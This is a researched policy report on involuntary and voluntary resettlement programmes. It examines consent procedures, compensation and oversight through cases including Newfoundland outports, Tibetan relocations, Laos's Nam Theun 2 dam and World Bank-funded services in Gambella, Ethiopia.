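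China was also much poorer in 1994 than in 2016, and parents may now be less willing to let a daughter leave school early. But the income and employment studies of the newer programme could not have detected this kind of harm, because most of the children who moved were still at school when the data ended.

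## Did asking for consent reduce the harm?

When officials in Boshan invited mountain villagers to move in 1994, nearly a quarter did not go. A programme that lets people decline ought to do less harm than one that moves everyone, because people who expect to lose can stay at home. Much depends, however, on what officials mean by consent. They use the word for at least four different things:

- a person agrees to move, usually by signing a form;
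- a community votes to move, and the result also affects those who voted against it;
- people choose where they will go;
- people can refuse without losing services, money or their good standing with officials.

A programme can offer people one kind of choice without the others. Indonesia's transmigrants volunteered to leave Java and Bali, but officials chose their villages. Families in Chicago's public housing had no say when the city demolished their homes, but they could choose where to live next.

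### Why the evidence is indirect

No study appears to have randomized consent, for example by giving some villages a veto and moving others regardless. Researchers can only compare programmes that asked people with programmes that did not, and volunteers are often the people who expect to gain.

Suppose moving would raise the yearly income of 60 households in a village by $100 each and lower the income of the other 40 by $200 each. If the government moves everyone, the average household loses $20 a year. If it asks for volunteers and only the 60 agree, the average household that moves gains $100. Asking prevents $8,000 in yearly losses because the other 40 households stay where they are, but it doesn't change how moving would affect any given household.

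Asking for consent protects people only if they can predict how a move will turn out for them and refusing wouldn't leave them worse off than going.

### Newfoundland: how many people have to agree?

In 1954, Newfoundland, on Canada's Atlantic coast, began asking its outports, small and often isolated fishing settlements, to agree to resettlement. The first programme paid people to leave only if the whole community agreed, and it let them choose where to go. Even so, Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador reports that rumours and scaremongering spread and that many families later moved back.

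In 1965 the federal and provincial governments started a second programme, which steered people towards "growth centres" where planners expected new industry to provide jobs. Under the procedure described in Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Resettlement Program*, at least half of a community's householders had to attend a public meeting. If the meeting favoured moving, a committee of three took round a petition that named the destination and needed signatures from 90 per cent of householders, lowered to 80 per cent by 1967. Officials also had to approve the destination, and Library and Archives Canada notes that most families could get money only by moving to a growth centre. The new rules made it easier for a community to approve a move but gave its members less choice about where they went.

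The petition also left many people out. Households averaged about five people, but each had one signature, from its head or, if the head was away, a spouse. The petition did not record what anyone else in the home wanted.

| Rules | Agreement required | Payment offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | every household | small sums, later $400 |
| 1965 | 90% of householders | $1,000 per household, plus $200 per member |
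| 1967 | 80% of householders | $1,000 per household, plus $200 per member |
| Until October 2021 | 90% of eligible residents | up to $270,000 per household |
| Since October 2021 | 75% of voting-age permanent residents | $250,000 to $270,000 per property owner |

Between 1965 and 1970 the programme moved 16,114 people from 119 communities. They gained better access to schools and health care, but the growth centres did not provide the jobs planners had expected. Old people, widows and large families struggled most, because their old houses were now worthless and they could not afford new ones. A cost-benefit study from the late 1960s estimated that the average householder would need more than twenty years of steady work to recover what the move had cost. Many Newfoundlanders still remember the programme bitterly, although *Reconstituting Rural Communities and Economies* (Withers, 2016) rejects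 the popular belief that the state forced families into slums.

None of this evidence compares the people who moved with similar people who stayed, so it can't show how much harm the votes prevented. It does show that a community can agree to a move that leaves some of its members much worse off. Neighbours could outvote a widow who wanted to stay, or she may have signed because she could not live there alone.

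The province still pays communities to relocate. Under the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Community Relocation Policy* (2021), residents have to make the request, and the government has to expect substantial savings over 20 years from ending services to the abandoned community. In October 2021 the government lowered the share of votes needed from 90 to 75 per cent.

Gaultois, an island town of fewer than 100 people, soon voted under the new threshold, having fallen short of 90 per cent in an earlier vote. CTV News' *Tiny former fishing village along Newfoundland's south coast considering resettlement* reported that more than 75 per cent of 78 respondents were in favour in a preliminary vote. But in the formal ballot of April 2023 only 64 per cent voted to leave, and the government stopped considering the request. VOCM, a local broadcaster, reported that some residents were upset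 because people who had moved away since the process began could still vote.

Who counts as a resident matters a great deal in such small places. William's Harbour in Labrador, which had a population of 15 in 2016, first voted to relocate in 2015, but two families went to court because the government had ruled that they were not permanent residents and could not vote. CTV News reported that the move later went ahead with the support of all eligible residents. In CTV News' *Money to move* (2018), a professor who studies migration warned that the province's offer can pit neighbours against one another.

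In Gaultois the "no" votes did stop the move, but nearly two thirds of voters wanted to leave and did not get the money to do so. Lowering the threshold would help more people who want to leave, but it would also take services away from more people who want to stay. The government could avoid this trade-off by paying each household that wants to leave, but it would still have to run a ferry for everyone else.

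### Chicago: no choice about leaving, some choice about where to go

In the 1990s Chicago began demolishing some of its public housing blocks and gave the families vouchers towards rent in private housing. *Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn 2016) compared children from demolished blocks with children from nearby blocks left standing. As adults, the displaced children were 9 per cent more likely to have a job and earned 16 per cent more. The published version (Chyn 2018) adds that they had fewer arrests for violent crime, and that those who moved when young were less likely to drop out of high school.

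The Chicago families had not volunteered to move. In Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that began in the 1990s, families applied for vouchers and a lottery decided who got them. Chyn explains in Spotlight on Poverty's *Big Benefits from Moving to a Better Neighborhood* that children of all ages benefited in Chicago, whereas in Moving to Opportunity only the children who moved when they were young did better as adults.

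One possible reason is that the families with the most to gain are the least likely to apply, a pattern that Chicago Policy Review's *Demolition, Displacement, and the Effect on Children in Chicago Public Housing* calls the "reverse Roy" effect. A parent may be too short of time or too wary of an unfamiliar area to take up an offer that would help a child twenty years later. If this explanation is right, asking for volunteers would have left out some of the children who gained most. That would weaken the argument that people can be relied on to judge whether moving would benefit them. But the study measured how the children fared, so it doesn't show whether their parents were glad to have moved.

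Vouchers may partly explain why displaced children fared better in Chicago than in Santiago, since a family with a voucher could avoid the worst locations. In Santiago, officials assigned families to estates, and the children who moved went on to earn less than those rehoused on site. But the two comparisons also differ in other ways. Chyn compared Chicago's displaced children with others who stayed in high-crime public housing, while the Santiago comparison was with children who got new homes. The Chicago families also moved fairly short distances to less disadvantaged areas, while many in Santiago went to the outskirts.

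The Chicago children did not attend high-quality schools after moving, and their parents' job prospects do not seem to explain the gains. In its summary of the research, the American Economic Association attributes the gains to safer and more stable communities. Officials could in principle have assigned families to such areas without giving them a choice. To find out what choice itself contributed, a city would have to give some displaced families vouchers and assign the others to flats in similar neighbourhoods.

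### What international standards require

The best-known international standard is free, prior and informed consent. "Free" means nobody coerces the people, "prior" means they are asked before the project goes ahead, and "informed" means they know what it involves and how it is likely to affect them. The standard mainly protects Indigenous peoples. The United Nations declaration on their rights, adopted in 2007, says nobody may relocate them without this consent.

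The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private lending arm, adopted the standard in 2012. *FPIC at the IFC* (2020), by the human rights organization NomoGaia, explains that companies borrowing from the IFC must identify any Indigenous peoples their project affects and find out whether the circumstances require consent. NomoGaia's *Missing PS7* reports that the IFC flagged 47 projects between 2012 and 2020 for possible effects on Indigenous peoples. The IFC nominally applied its Indigenous peoples standard to 29 of them, but publicly documented consent only once.

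Some of the other 28 projects may not have needed consent, and some companies may have obtained it without publishing the record. But without a public record, outsiders can't check whether the people affected agreed or what they were told beforehand.

Other lenders use similar wording for a weaker requirement. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's *Environmental and Social Framework* (2024) lists both "Free, Prior and Informed Consent" and "Free, Prior and Informed Consultation" among its terms. A lender that requires only consultation can let a project proceed after people have said no.

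People who are not Indigenous usually have less protection. The IFC's separate standard for involuntary resettlement is meant to limit the damage, on the assumption that some people will have to move against their will. Campaigners argue that it does not work. Bank Information Center's *Civil Society Submission on IFC Performance Standard 5* (2026) says that displaced people still lose their livelihoods, go short of food and suffer psychological trauma. The submission is an advocacy document and does not show whether they would have fared even worse without the standard.

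A more practical test of consent is what happens if people refuse. One lender's rules, reproduced by Bankwatch (2020), put land sales in a separate category if the buyer can't expropriate the land when negotiations fail. The World Bank similarly calls resettlement voluntary only if people give informed consent and have the power to choose, and they have that power only if the project's location isn't fixed. By this test, people in the path of a reservoir can't consent, however generous the offer.

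### Is relocation in China voluntary?

China's government says its poverty relocation is voluntary. Wilmsen and Wang (2015), in *Voluntary and involuntary resettlement in China*, compared one such programme with the compulsory removals for the Three Gorges Dam. The voluntary programme was relatively successful and the dam resettlement less so, but Wilmsen and Wang attribute the difference to planning that put people's needs first, rather than to volunteering. They call the division between voluntary and involuntary resettlement false. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a dam and an anti-poverty programme differ in so many ways that comparing these two cases can't rule out a benefit from consent.

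The dispute is sharpest over Tibet. Human Rights Watch's *Educate the Masses to Change Their Minds* (2024) distinguishes between relocating individual households, which covered 567,000 people between 2016 and 2020, and relocating whole villages, which covers about 140,000 people in 500 villages. A poor household offered individual relocation can often decline because officials can meet their quota with another family, but when officials plan to move a whole village, every household has to sign.

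In Rongmar, a herding community, more than 200 of 262 households at first did not agree to move to a site about 1,000 kilometres away. Officials had already set the date of the move, and everyone had signed by then. Human Rights Watch found no case of a village, or anyone in it, avoiding a planned move. In an official survey of 120 households in another herding area, 40 per cent said they had relocated voluntarily, while 57 per cent said they had agreed because they felt obliged to "meet the requirements of Party policies".

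The government rejects the charge of coercion. Wu Yingjie, then the Communist Party's leader in Tibet, acknowledged in 2020 that some older people had been hard to persuade, but said that everyone eventually moved voluntarily. *Report on relocation program in Xizang ill-intentioned, shows clear bias* (2024), a reply in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese scholars who say that residents make the decision, are generally satisfied and can return to their old homes when they graze animals. It also objects that Human Rights Watch did no field research in Tibet.

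The organization relied mainly on Chinese state media because the government rarely lets independent researchers in. But those reports are meant to praise the programme, so they are unlikely to exaggerate people's reluctance. *The Construction of Consent for High-altitude Resettlement in Tibet* (Nyima and Yeh, 2023) reached similar conclusions from remote interviews with 93 herders and 29 officials. Nyima, who comes from the area, found the interviewees through personal contacts, so they may not be typical. Even so, the officials' accounts support those of the herders.

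A signature is a proxy for willingness to move. In Tibet, officials' careers depended on collecting signatures from everyone, so their superiors could learn very little from the signatures about what people wanted. One township head told Nyima and Yeh that officials had to meet the target even against herders' wishes: "Otherwise, we ourselves will be in trouble." A unanimous result does not prove coercion, as William's Harbour shows, but 15 people can agree much more easily than 140,000. People are more clearly free to refuse when some do and their refusal changes what happens.

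### How officials obtain agreement

Nyima and Yeh describe three steps. Officials first ask herders whether they want to move and, if not, why. A county head explained that the aim was "not necessarily to really resolve" the objections but to find a way round them. Officials then hold village meetings and take some people to see the new houses, which have running water and internet. At this point 76 of the 93 herders were still unconvinced. Finally, officials visit the remaining households one by one until they sign.

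Officials make it harder to refuse by withdrawing services or threatening to. In the farming village of Dokha, an official told residents that the government would stop repairing the road, so future generations would have to come and go on foot. In Tsonyi county, officials moved children's boarding schools to the resettlement site, more than 600 kilometres away, before their parents had agreed to go. A herder named Taklha signed six months after his three children's schools moved. Elsewhere in China, authorities have let infrastructure decay until residents had little choice but to leave.

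The home visits wear people down. Some families in Rongmar received more than a dozen. In Dokha, 11 of the 31 households refused for at least three years. One meeting there lasted until 1 a.m. When a religious elder moved to a cave far from the village, the official in charge followed him to continue the argument. Officials elsewhere warned herders that if they still refused, more senior officials would take over and might be less pleasant.

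In Tibet, the requirement that every household agree gave each family a veto, but it also became a source of pressure. Poorer families often wanted the new houses and subsidies but could not have them while a neighbour held out. Officials got village leaders to sign first at public meetings, then used their signatures to persuade others. In Dokha they also enlisted the elder's son and grandchildren. Newfoundland's first programme also required unanimity, but a community there could refuse and stay where it was.

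Even people who agreed willingly often lacked the information to judge the offer. Officials told herders that they could keep raising livestock in their home area after the move, but one county official privately called this arrangement a stopgap to get signatures. Official slogans promised that people would get rich, but in a 2021 survey of 700 people at Sinpori, a large resettlement site near Lhasa, 63 per cent had trouble finding suitable work three years after moving, and 43 per cent would have gone back if they could. Results were also poor where families had been freer to decline. In a 2020 survey of 1,739 households in the individual programme, 52 per cent were dissatisfied, partly because their living costs had risen along with their incomes.

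Accurate news from earlier movers could have helped people decide whether to move, but officials threatened to punish anyone who spread "rumours". In 2020 they publicly criticized three herders in Nyima county for sharing stories in a village chat group. In one story, a man who had moved was caught stealing because he had no meat to eat. Two years later, a county government report recommended making sure that resettled people had meat.

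## Did compensation prevent impoverishment?

When people can't refuse to move, the authorities usually promise to pay for what they lose. In *An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement* (2002), the sociologist Michael Cernea and the economist Ravi Kanbur debate whether such payments work. They cite an estimate that projects in India displaced more than 20 million people between 1950 and 1980 and left about three quarters of them worse off. Chinese researchers estimated that of more than 20 million people displaced by dams and other water projects, about a third resettled well, a third passably and a third badly. Both estimates are rough and lack a comparison group, but most of these people lived under governments that paid some compensation.

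### Why a project can pass without paying anyone

Economists have often judged projects by the compensation principle, which approves a project if the winners could pay the losers and still gain, whether or not they pay. Suppose a dam brings irrigation to 80 households, which gain 2 units of income each, and floods the farms of 20 others, which lose 5 units each:

(80 × 2) − (20 × 5) = 160 − 100 = 60

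The total rises by 60, so the dam passes. To pay the losers in full, the government would have to collect 100 of the 160 units gained, or 1.25 from each winner.

| | Each of 80 winners | Each of 20 losers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | +2 | −5 | +60 |
| Winners pay in full | +0.75 | 0 | +60 |

Compensation itself would not change the total, but valuing farms and delivering the money costs something, which would lower it. Any planner, human or AI, that maximizes only the total would therefore choose not to pay.

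The principle came out of a dispute among British economists in the 1930s. Lionel Robbins argued that economists cannot scientifically weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Roy Harrod replied that they could then recommend almost nothing, not even the repeal of the Corn Laws, the old tariffs on imported grain, because repeal had cost landlords money. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor responded that if a policy raises total income, the government can always compensate the losers, so economists can recommend the policy without comparing anyone's happiness.

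Kanbur points out that this principle only works if someone actually pays the compensation. Otherwise it amounts to adding up gains and losses as if a unit of income mattered equally to everyone. Most economists prefer to give more weight to the losses of the poor. If the 20 flooded households are poor and each unit they lose counts as *w* units, the net gain is 160 − 100*w*, and the dam does more harm than good once *w* is above 1.6.

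The World Bank put weights of this kind into its operational manual in 1980, but its staff hardly ever used them, according to the economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees, whom Kanbur quotes. Little and Mirrlees blamed the pressure to lend, and added that an analyst who honestly reported against several projects would never have been promoted.

Some economists hoped that losses would even out over many projects, so that a family harmed by a bridge one year might gain from a railway the next. That hope is reasonable for small losses that fall at random, but a dam can take a family's whole livelihood at once. A later railway may be of little use to people who no longer have crops to send to market.

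### Eight ways of becoming poor

Cernea, who wrote the World Bank's first resettlement policy, compared field studies from many countries to find out how displaced people became poor. His *IRR* describes eight recurring risks and a measure to counter each one. Whether cash could also counter these risks is a separate question, and the answers in the last column are inferences from how each loss comes about.

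| Risk | Cernea's countermeasure | Can cash replace the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Landlessness | replacement land | sometimes, if similar land is for sale |
| Joblessness | new employment | rarely for long |
| Homelessness | new houses | often, if the payment covers a whole new house |
| Marginalization, or sliding down the social scale | social inclusion | partly, since it replaces income but not status |
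| Illness and death | better health care | no |
| Food insecurity | adequate nutrition | for a time, if there is food to buy |
| Loss of common property, such as forest and pasture | restored community assets | rarely, because no single family owns it |
| Broken social ties | rebuilt networks and communities | no |

The risks vary widely from place to place. At Kiambere in Kenya, where a hydropower project displaced farmers, Mburugu (1993) found that average landholdings fell from 13 to 6 hectares and family income by 82 per cent. Around the Akosombo reservoir in Ghana, the share of people with schistosomiasis, a disease caused by freshwater parasites, rose from 1.8 per cent before resettlement to 75 per cent among adults living by the lake. Pandey and colleagues (1997) found that none of seven projects in the Indian state of Orissa had paid anything for common land.

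Even where cash could replace a loss, people often receive too little. Among the many reasons Cernea lists, officials leave assets off the inventory, undervalue them, pay late or keep part of the money, and land prices rise when hundreds of families look for land at the same time. Valuations can also be arbitrary. In 2002 the Mexican government wanted 3,000 hectares near San Salvador Atenco for an airport and offered the farmers a low price. After the farmers blocked a highway and took officials hostage, the government announced a 700 per cent increase. The farmers still refused, and the government cancelled the airport.

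Full and prompt payment would still not make up for lost income growth. Suppose a family and its neighbours all earn 100 a year, and the neighbours' incomes grow by 3 per cent a year. The family has to move, and its income doesn't grow for five years. By then the neighbours earn 116. If the family's income then grows at the same 3 per cent, it will always be about 14 per cent below theirs. To catch up, the family's income has to grow faster than the neighbours' incomes, which takes new investment.

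### Cernea and Kanbur's disagreement

Both men think that governments should pay compensation but that compensation alone is not enough. Kanbur would add general safety nets, which support anyone whose income falls too low, whatever the reason. Officials will never design perfect compensation for every project, and a safety net would help some of the people they miss.

Cernea welcomes this but doubts it would restore people's livelihoods. A safety net prevents destitution, which is a lower standard. If a household's income falls from 10 to 5 and the safety net guarantees 4, the household gets nothing. Resettlement policies usually promise to improve livelihoods or at least restore them, and Cernea argues that replacing lost assets cannot by itself improve them. He wants projects to invest in the people they displace and give them a share of the benefits.

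Governments already invest in people who volunteer to resettle. Eriksen (1999) compared 18 World Bank projects in five countries, pairing voluntary with involuntary resettlement in the same country. Volunteers typically got free land, tools, tax holidays and training, and kept what they owned at home. People forced to move got compensation for what they had lost, but no additional investment.

Cernea overstates the case a little when he treats compensation as unable to improve anyone's life. A farmer with poor land may do better with the cash if he or she has a good idea for a shop, the skills to run it and some customers. But forced resettlement programmes include many people who have none of these.

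Kanbur raises a harder case for Cernea, in which a project pays well and invests generously but still leaves a few poor people worse off. Stopping the project would protect them but keep other poor people from gaining. A planner who refuses this trade-off must give infinite weight to a single poor person's loss, and would approve almost no project. Cernea does not propose this, and calls it untenable to abandon every project that moves people, but he thinks planners should first look for ways to avoid moving anyone, such as rerouting a road.

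The writer Arundhati Roy, whom Kanbur also quotes, thinks arguments about method miss the point. She believes big dams do more harm than good and get built because politicians, builders and consultants profit from them. If she is right, a better formula would change little, since the people applying it would still choose the result they wanted.

### What happened to people displaced by dams

Thayer Scudder, an American anthropologist, began studying dam resettlement in 1956. For *The Future of Large Dams* (2005), he surveyed 50 dams and found enough information to judge resettled people's living standards at 44. Living standards improved at 3 dams, returned to their earlier level at 5 and got worse at 36 (82 per cent). Bad outcomes were associated with too few trained staff, too little money, weak political will and few ways for resettled people to earn a living. Outcomes were better where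 people took part in planning and had new opportunities such as irrigated farming.

The survey can't separate the effects of these conditions. It also isn't a random sample of the world's dams, because Scudder needed cases that someone had already studied, and researchers may be drawn to places where things have gone wrong. Even so, such a lopsided result would be hard to explain by selection alone.

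Later reviews give little sign of improvement. *The Impacts on Livelihoods and Social Capital from Dam-Induced Resettlement* (Minardi, 2019) pools peer-reviewed studies and reports that the changes families experience are often negative. *Resettlement from large dams*, a review by the London research institute IIED, notes that international lenders have kept tightening their rules since the 1990s. But it finds no confirmation in scientific journals that displaced people have fared better as a result.

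World Bank evaluators concluded that a country's commitment was the key to successful resettlement. They contrasted India, where the idea that projects should restore incomes was only slowly gaining acceptance, with China, where it was a clear mandate and resettlement succeeded even at Yantan, a remote site.

### Nam Theun 2 and its income target

The reservoir of the Nam Theun 2 hydropower project in Laos displaced about 6,300 people on the Nakai Plateau. Besides promising payment, the project set a Household Income Target, which appears in the Nam Theun 2 Power Company's own account, *Nakai Resettlement Reality* (2021). The concession agreement made three outside experts, including Scudder, responsible for reviewing the project independently (Panel of Experts, 2013).

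Planners expected the resettlement period to last about nine years. In November 2010 the Panel of Experts (2010) asked whether the resettled families' incomes were falling and their debts rising. In later project surveys, most households were above the income target. But in 2015 the panel still advised continuing the programme until the end of 2017, according to a World Bank summary, to make sure that improvements in livelihoods would last.

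The government then asked to end the resettlement period immediately. The Panel of Experts (2018) had set conditions for closing it and returned in mid-2018 to check whether they had been met. The period ended in July 2018 on the panel's recommendation, according to the World Bank's *Nam Theun 2 Project Overview and Update*.

Critics thought this was too early. For River Resource Hub's *Nam Theun 2 Hydropower Project* (2018), researchers interviewed 18 households or groups in eight resettled villages and found delays in allocating land and issuing titles, soil damaged by cash crops, too little pasture and falling fish catches. River Resource Hub acknowledges that these interviews may not be representative of all affected villagers.

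The two sides were partly measuring different things. An income target covers what a family earns in a given year, and a family can meet it by catching more fish than the reservoir can replace. Recovery means that the family can go on earning. The panel understood this, and its contractual role gave it enough influence to keep the programme going after most households had reached the target. A compensation payment brings no such continued support, because the project's obligation normally ends once the money is paid.

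The income target also applied only to people resettled from the plateau. Water from the dam flows into another river, the Xe Bang Fai, where it affected the livelihoods of people in about 150 communities. According to River Resource Hub's *Nam Theun 2*, the programme to help them ran out of money early, and the company handed it over to the government at the beginning of 2013, against the panel's advice.

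Scudder resigned from the panel in 2014. For most of his career, he had believed that a well-run dam could do more good than harm, but at 84 he concluded that large dams are not worth their cost, as Leslie (2014) reported in the New York Times.

### Sardar Sarovar: land for some, cash for others

Compensation seems to have worked better at the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river, at least for families who received land. In 1979 a tribunal ruled that a family losing more than a quarter of its farm should get at least two hectares of irrigable land. The state of Gujarat extended this offer to many people without formal title after early failures that an independent review criticized in 1992.

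Aiyar and Kaushal (2018), in *Are Resettled Oustees from the Sardar Sarovar Dam Project Better Off Today than Their Former Neighbors Who Were Not Ousted?*, compared families who moved from forest villages to Gujarat's resettlement sites with former neighbours who stayed. About three decades after the first moves, the resettled families were more likely to own televisions, mobile phones and vehicles, and had better access to schools, hospitals and markets. Yet more than half said they would rather go back to their old villages.

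The comparison probably makes resettlement look somewhat better than it was, because it omits families who gave up and left the sites, and because the reservoir also disrupted life for some of the families who were not resettled. Still, the differences in possessions are large enough that many resettled families probably gained materially. Many of them still missed the forest and river, and no land record would have shown how much they valued these.

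Upstream, in Madhya Pradesh, the state gave many families cash to buy land. Middlemen used forged deeds to sell land to some of them. In 2017 India's Supreme Court awarded 6 million rupees each to 681 families who were still owed land, and 1.5 million each to 1,358 families who had taken the cash and been defrauded in land sales.

### Cash, land or a share of the revenue

Cash is quick to hand over and lets people decide what they need. *Expropriation, compensation and transitions to new livelihoods* examines Ethiopian farmers who lost an average of 70 per cent of their land to a large factory. They received about five times their annual spending, and eight months later they were consuming more than before. The payment was generous and clearly prevented immediate hardship. But if the remaining land could cover 30 per cent of their old spending, the cash would cover the rest for about seven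 years. A survey after eight months therefore can't distinguish families who had found a new livelihood from those using up their savings.

Land protects farmers against rising prices better than cash does, and it lets them keep using their skills. But the quality of the land matters a great deal, as the badly matched settlers in Indonesia discovered. Koenig describes an early failure at the Hirakud dam in India, completed in 1956. The government planned to replace land with land and built new settlements with schools and temples, but only 11 per cent of the displaced people chose to live there, and none of the settlements got water from the dam's canals. She found that by 2001 projects had become better at replacing farmland but still did little about lost jobs and common property. Replacement land also doesn't solve the problem for shopkeepers or farm labourers who never owned any.

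A share of the project's revenue could also help these people, and it would continue after the first payment is spent. *The Economics of Involuntary Resettlement* (Cernea, 1999) presents it as a way to fund recovery without raising all the money before construction begins. Cernea has also compared people who give up land for a dam to investors who expect a return. Since 2006, China has used a version of this idea, paying each person displaced by large and medium-sized reservoirs 600 yuan a year for 20 years, largely from a charge on electricity.

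Revenue sharing has its own risks. The money may arrive years after people have lost their farms, and a fixed sum loses value as prices rise. It also depends on honest administrators. River Resource Hub reports that the experts at Nam Theun 2 wanted to dismantle and rebuild the authority in charge of the dam's watershed because of corruption and poor governance.

No study has randomly assigned displaced families to cash, land and revenue sharing, so any ranking of the three is uncertain. For farmers, the evidence favours good land with some cash for the first few seasons. Revenue sharing looks most useful as an addition, because the electricity income comes too late to feed a family just after it moves.

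### Could Addis Ababa have afforded to pay everyone?

Governments often say they can't afford to do more. Bryan and colleagues tested this for Addis Ababa by estimating what the city spent on tenants evicted from government-owned housing and the value of the land it gained. A new flat cost about US$22,000 to build, and the city sold it to an evicted household for US$10,500. The US$11,500 difference was a subsidy, but a household had to find a down payment and take on a mortgage to receive it.

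The land under a typical slum house was worth about US$33,000 at auction:

30 square metres × US$1,100 = US$33,000

That would leave the city with US$21,500 per household after paying the subsidy. The estimate uses 2013 auction prices for development-ready plots, and selling a lot of cleared land at once could lower the price. Bryan and colleagues also give a lower figure, based on private rents for similar slum houses. At US$720 a year, and a price of 15 times the annual rent, each house was worth about US$11,000, slightly less than the subsidy. The clearances pay for themselves only if the city redevelops or sells the land, and by 2021 it had done neither.

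The calculation also counts the cost to the evicted households as zero, on the grounds that their economic losses were negligible. That leaves out the damage to their social ties.

Private renters and squatters, about 20 per cent of the households surveyed, generally received nothing. About 11 per cent of government tenants also said they were offered no new home. Owners got a plot of land, usually further out, and cash worth about two years' income. At the auction price, the city could easily have paid the renters as well. For every 100 households, the surplus on the land of the 68 government tenants would come to about US$1.46 million. Two years' rent for the 20 renting households would cost about US$29,000, or 2 per cent of that surplus.

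The renters did not fare clearly worse than the people who received compensation. They moved about half as far, probably because they could choose where to go, and their earnings rose. But their monthly rent per household member increased by about 230 birr, from a base of 313. They also had less to lose than the government tenants, who had been paying almost no rent to live in the city centre.

### What the World Bank now requires

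The World Bank's resettlement goals became more ambitious. Its first policy, in 1980, aimed to restore displaced people's incomes and improve them if possible. By 1990 the Bank aimed to improve incomes, or at least restore them, and a 2001 revision called for enough investment to let displaced people share in a project's benefits. Cernea complained that the money and methods had not kept up with the promises.

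The current rules, in Environmental and Social Standard 5, have applied to new projects since October 2018. Borrowers must pay replacement cost, which is the market price plus the expense of buying a substitute, normally before taking the land. They must offer replacement land to people who live off the land, unless they can show that none of equal value is available. People with no legal claim to the land they occupy get help resettling and are paid for their buildings and other assets, but not for the land. Under these rules, Addis Ababa's renters and squatters would have been entitled to some help.

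The standard still aims to improve livelihoods or at least restore them, but it defines restoration as a return to the level before displacement or before the project began, whichever is higher. The Bank's 1988 guidelines set a higher target, which included the growth people would have enjoyed without the project. Under the current definition, a family that earns 100 again after five years has recovered, even if the neighbours who stayed now earn 116.

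## Could a programme be stopped or undone once harm appeared?

A government that has chosen a bad site or paid too little can still limit the damage, but only if it finds out early, stops moving people and helps those who want to go home. Officials who don't know that a programme is hurting people have no reason to halt it, and if they halt it late, people may have nothing left to go back to.

### Gambella: an investigation slower than the programme

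In 2010 Ethiopia's government resumed villagization, with plans to move 1.5 million people in four regions. In Gambella, on the border with what is now South Sudan, the regional government planned to move 45,000 households in three years. It promised them schools, clinics and help with farming, and said the moves were voluntary.

Human Rights Watch's *Waiting Here for Death* (2012), based on more than 100 interviews, gives a very different account. People said that soldiers threatened and beat those who resisted, and that the new villages had dry, uncleared land and no food aid. Officials had moved people in October and November, just before the maize harvest. Some walked back to their old fields for food and found that baboons and rats had destroyed the crop.

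Foreign donors were involved because they helped pay for local services through a national programme called Promoting Basic Services. The World Bank had put nearly $2 billion into it over a decade, according to *Leaked report says World Bank violated own rules in Ethiopia* (2015), an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Donors had made their own assessments in Gambella and concluded that people were moving voluntarily. In September 2012, Anuak refugees, members of an Indigenous people of the region, complained to the Inspection Panel, the Bank's independent body that hears from people who believe its projects have harmed them. Their *Request for Inspection* (2012) noted that the Bank's board was about to vote on a third phase of funding.

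| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The regional government starts moving people |
| January 2012 | Human Rights Watch publishes its findings |
| September 2012 | The refugees complain, and the Bank approves the third phase |
| July 2013 | The Bank's board authorizes an investigation |
| 2013 | The campaign ends, after moving 37,883 households in Gambella, about 60 per cent of the total |
| November 2014 | The Panel completes its report |
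| February 2015 | The board approves a plan of action |

The World Bank's Inspection Panel could not have stopped the villagization campaign, which had already ended, and it did not try to verify the reports of violence. It concluded that the taking of land and the use of force were not consequences of the Bank's services programme. It also decided that the Bank's resettlement policy did not apply, because the services programme had begun four years before villagization and covered people whether they moved or not. But it found that Bank staff had not properly assessed the risk of running the two programmes in the same districts, and that they should have applied the Bank's policy on Indigenous peoples.

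Inclusive Development International, the nonprofit that had helped the refugees complain, accused the Panel of a whitewash. Its *Ethiopia PBS Request for Inspection* points out that the Bank's grants supplied most of the money local governments spent on running costs, and that these governments could choose how to improve services. Gambella chose villagization. The grants could therefore have paid for the relocations without anyone diverting money from its official purpose.

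This is a strong objection. The programme may not have needed relocation across Ethiopia as a whole, but its money may still have paid for relocation in Gambella. This is unproven, because the Panel had no access to the government's financial records and audits in Gambella were five years behind.

The other replies did not settle the matter. Bank management maintained that its staff had followed the rules. But the US Treasury's *U.S. Position on the World Bank's Inspection Panel Investigation Report* (2015) says that the Panel had gone further in discussions than in its report. The Treasury understood that the Bank's lapses had contributed to the lack of services and the loss of livelihoods at the new sites.

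Most of what anyone knows about the moves comes from testimony:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| About 60% of households moved | government statistics |
| Officials used force and threats | interviews by Human Rights Watch and by the Panel's own expert |
| People moved willingly | government statements, donors' assessments and a meeting the government organized for the Panel |
| Land and services at the new sites were poor | interviews and the Panel's visits |

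The testimony that force was used is fairly convincing, because the interviewers worked separately. The Panel's expert, the anthropologist Eisei Kurimoto, told ICIJ that officials "always went with armed policemen and soldiers". But none of this evidence measures how the people who moved fared compared with similar people who stayed.

The Bank's performance data could hardly have revealed the problem. *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review*, Sederlof's assessment for the Bank's evaluation group, records that infant mortality in Ethiopia fell from 59 to 48 per 1,000 births between 2011 and 2016. The review discusses the Gambella complaint but lists unintended impacts as "None noted". Gambella has only about 0.4 per cent of Ethiopia's people. If infant mortality there had doubled from 50 to 100 per 1,000, the national rate would have risen by about 0.2, too little to notice beside a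 fall of 11. Officials could have looked for local damage in the programme's regional results, but their success was measured by the national total.

Complaints can reveal problems that don't show up in averages, if people dare to make them. Ethiopia had local complaint offices, but Human Rights Watch told the Bank in a letter that the refugees said they would never have used them because the government was involved. The same fear can affect survey answers. The share of citizens dissatisfied with local services fell from 67 per cent in 2013 to 11 per cent in 2017. Services had improved in much of the country, but some people may also have been afraid to criticize them.

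### What the World Bank didn't know about its own projects

Gambella was unusual because the Bank's money did not formally pay for resettlement. Where a Bank project did require people to move, the borrower had to write a plan and report on its progress. The World Bank's *Involuntary Resettlement Portfolio Review* (2014) checked the files of 59 such projects, all at least three years old. Of the 44 where relocation was relevant, reviewers rated the outcome satisfactory or nearly so in 15 and unsatisfactory in 2, and could not tell what the outcome was in the other 27.

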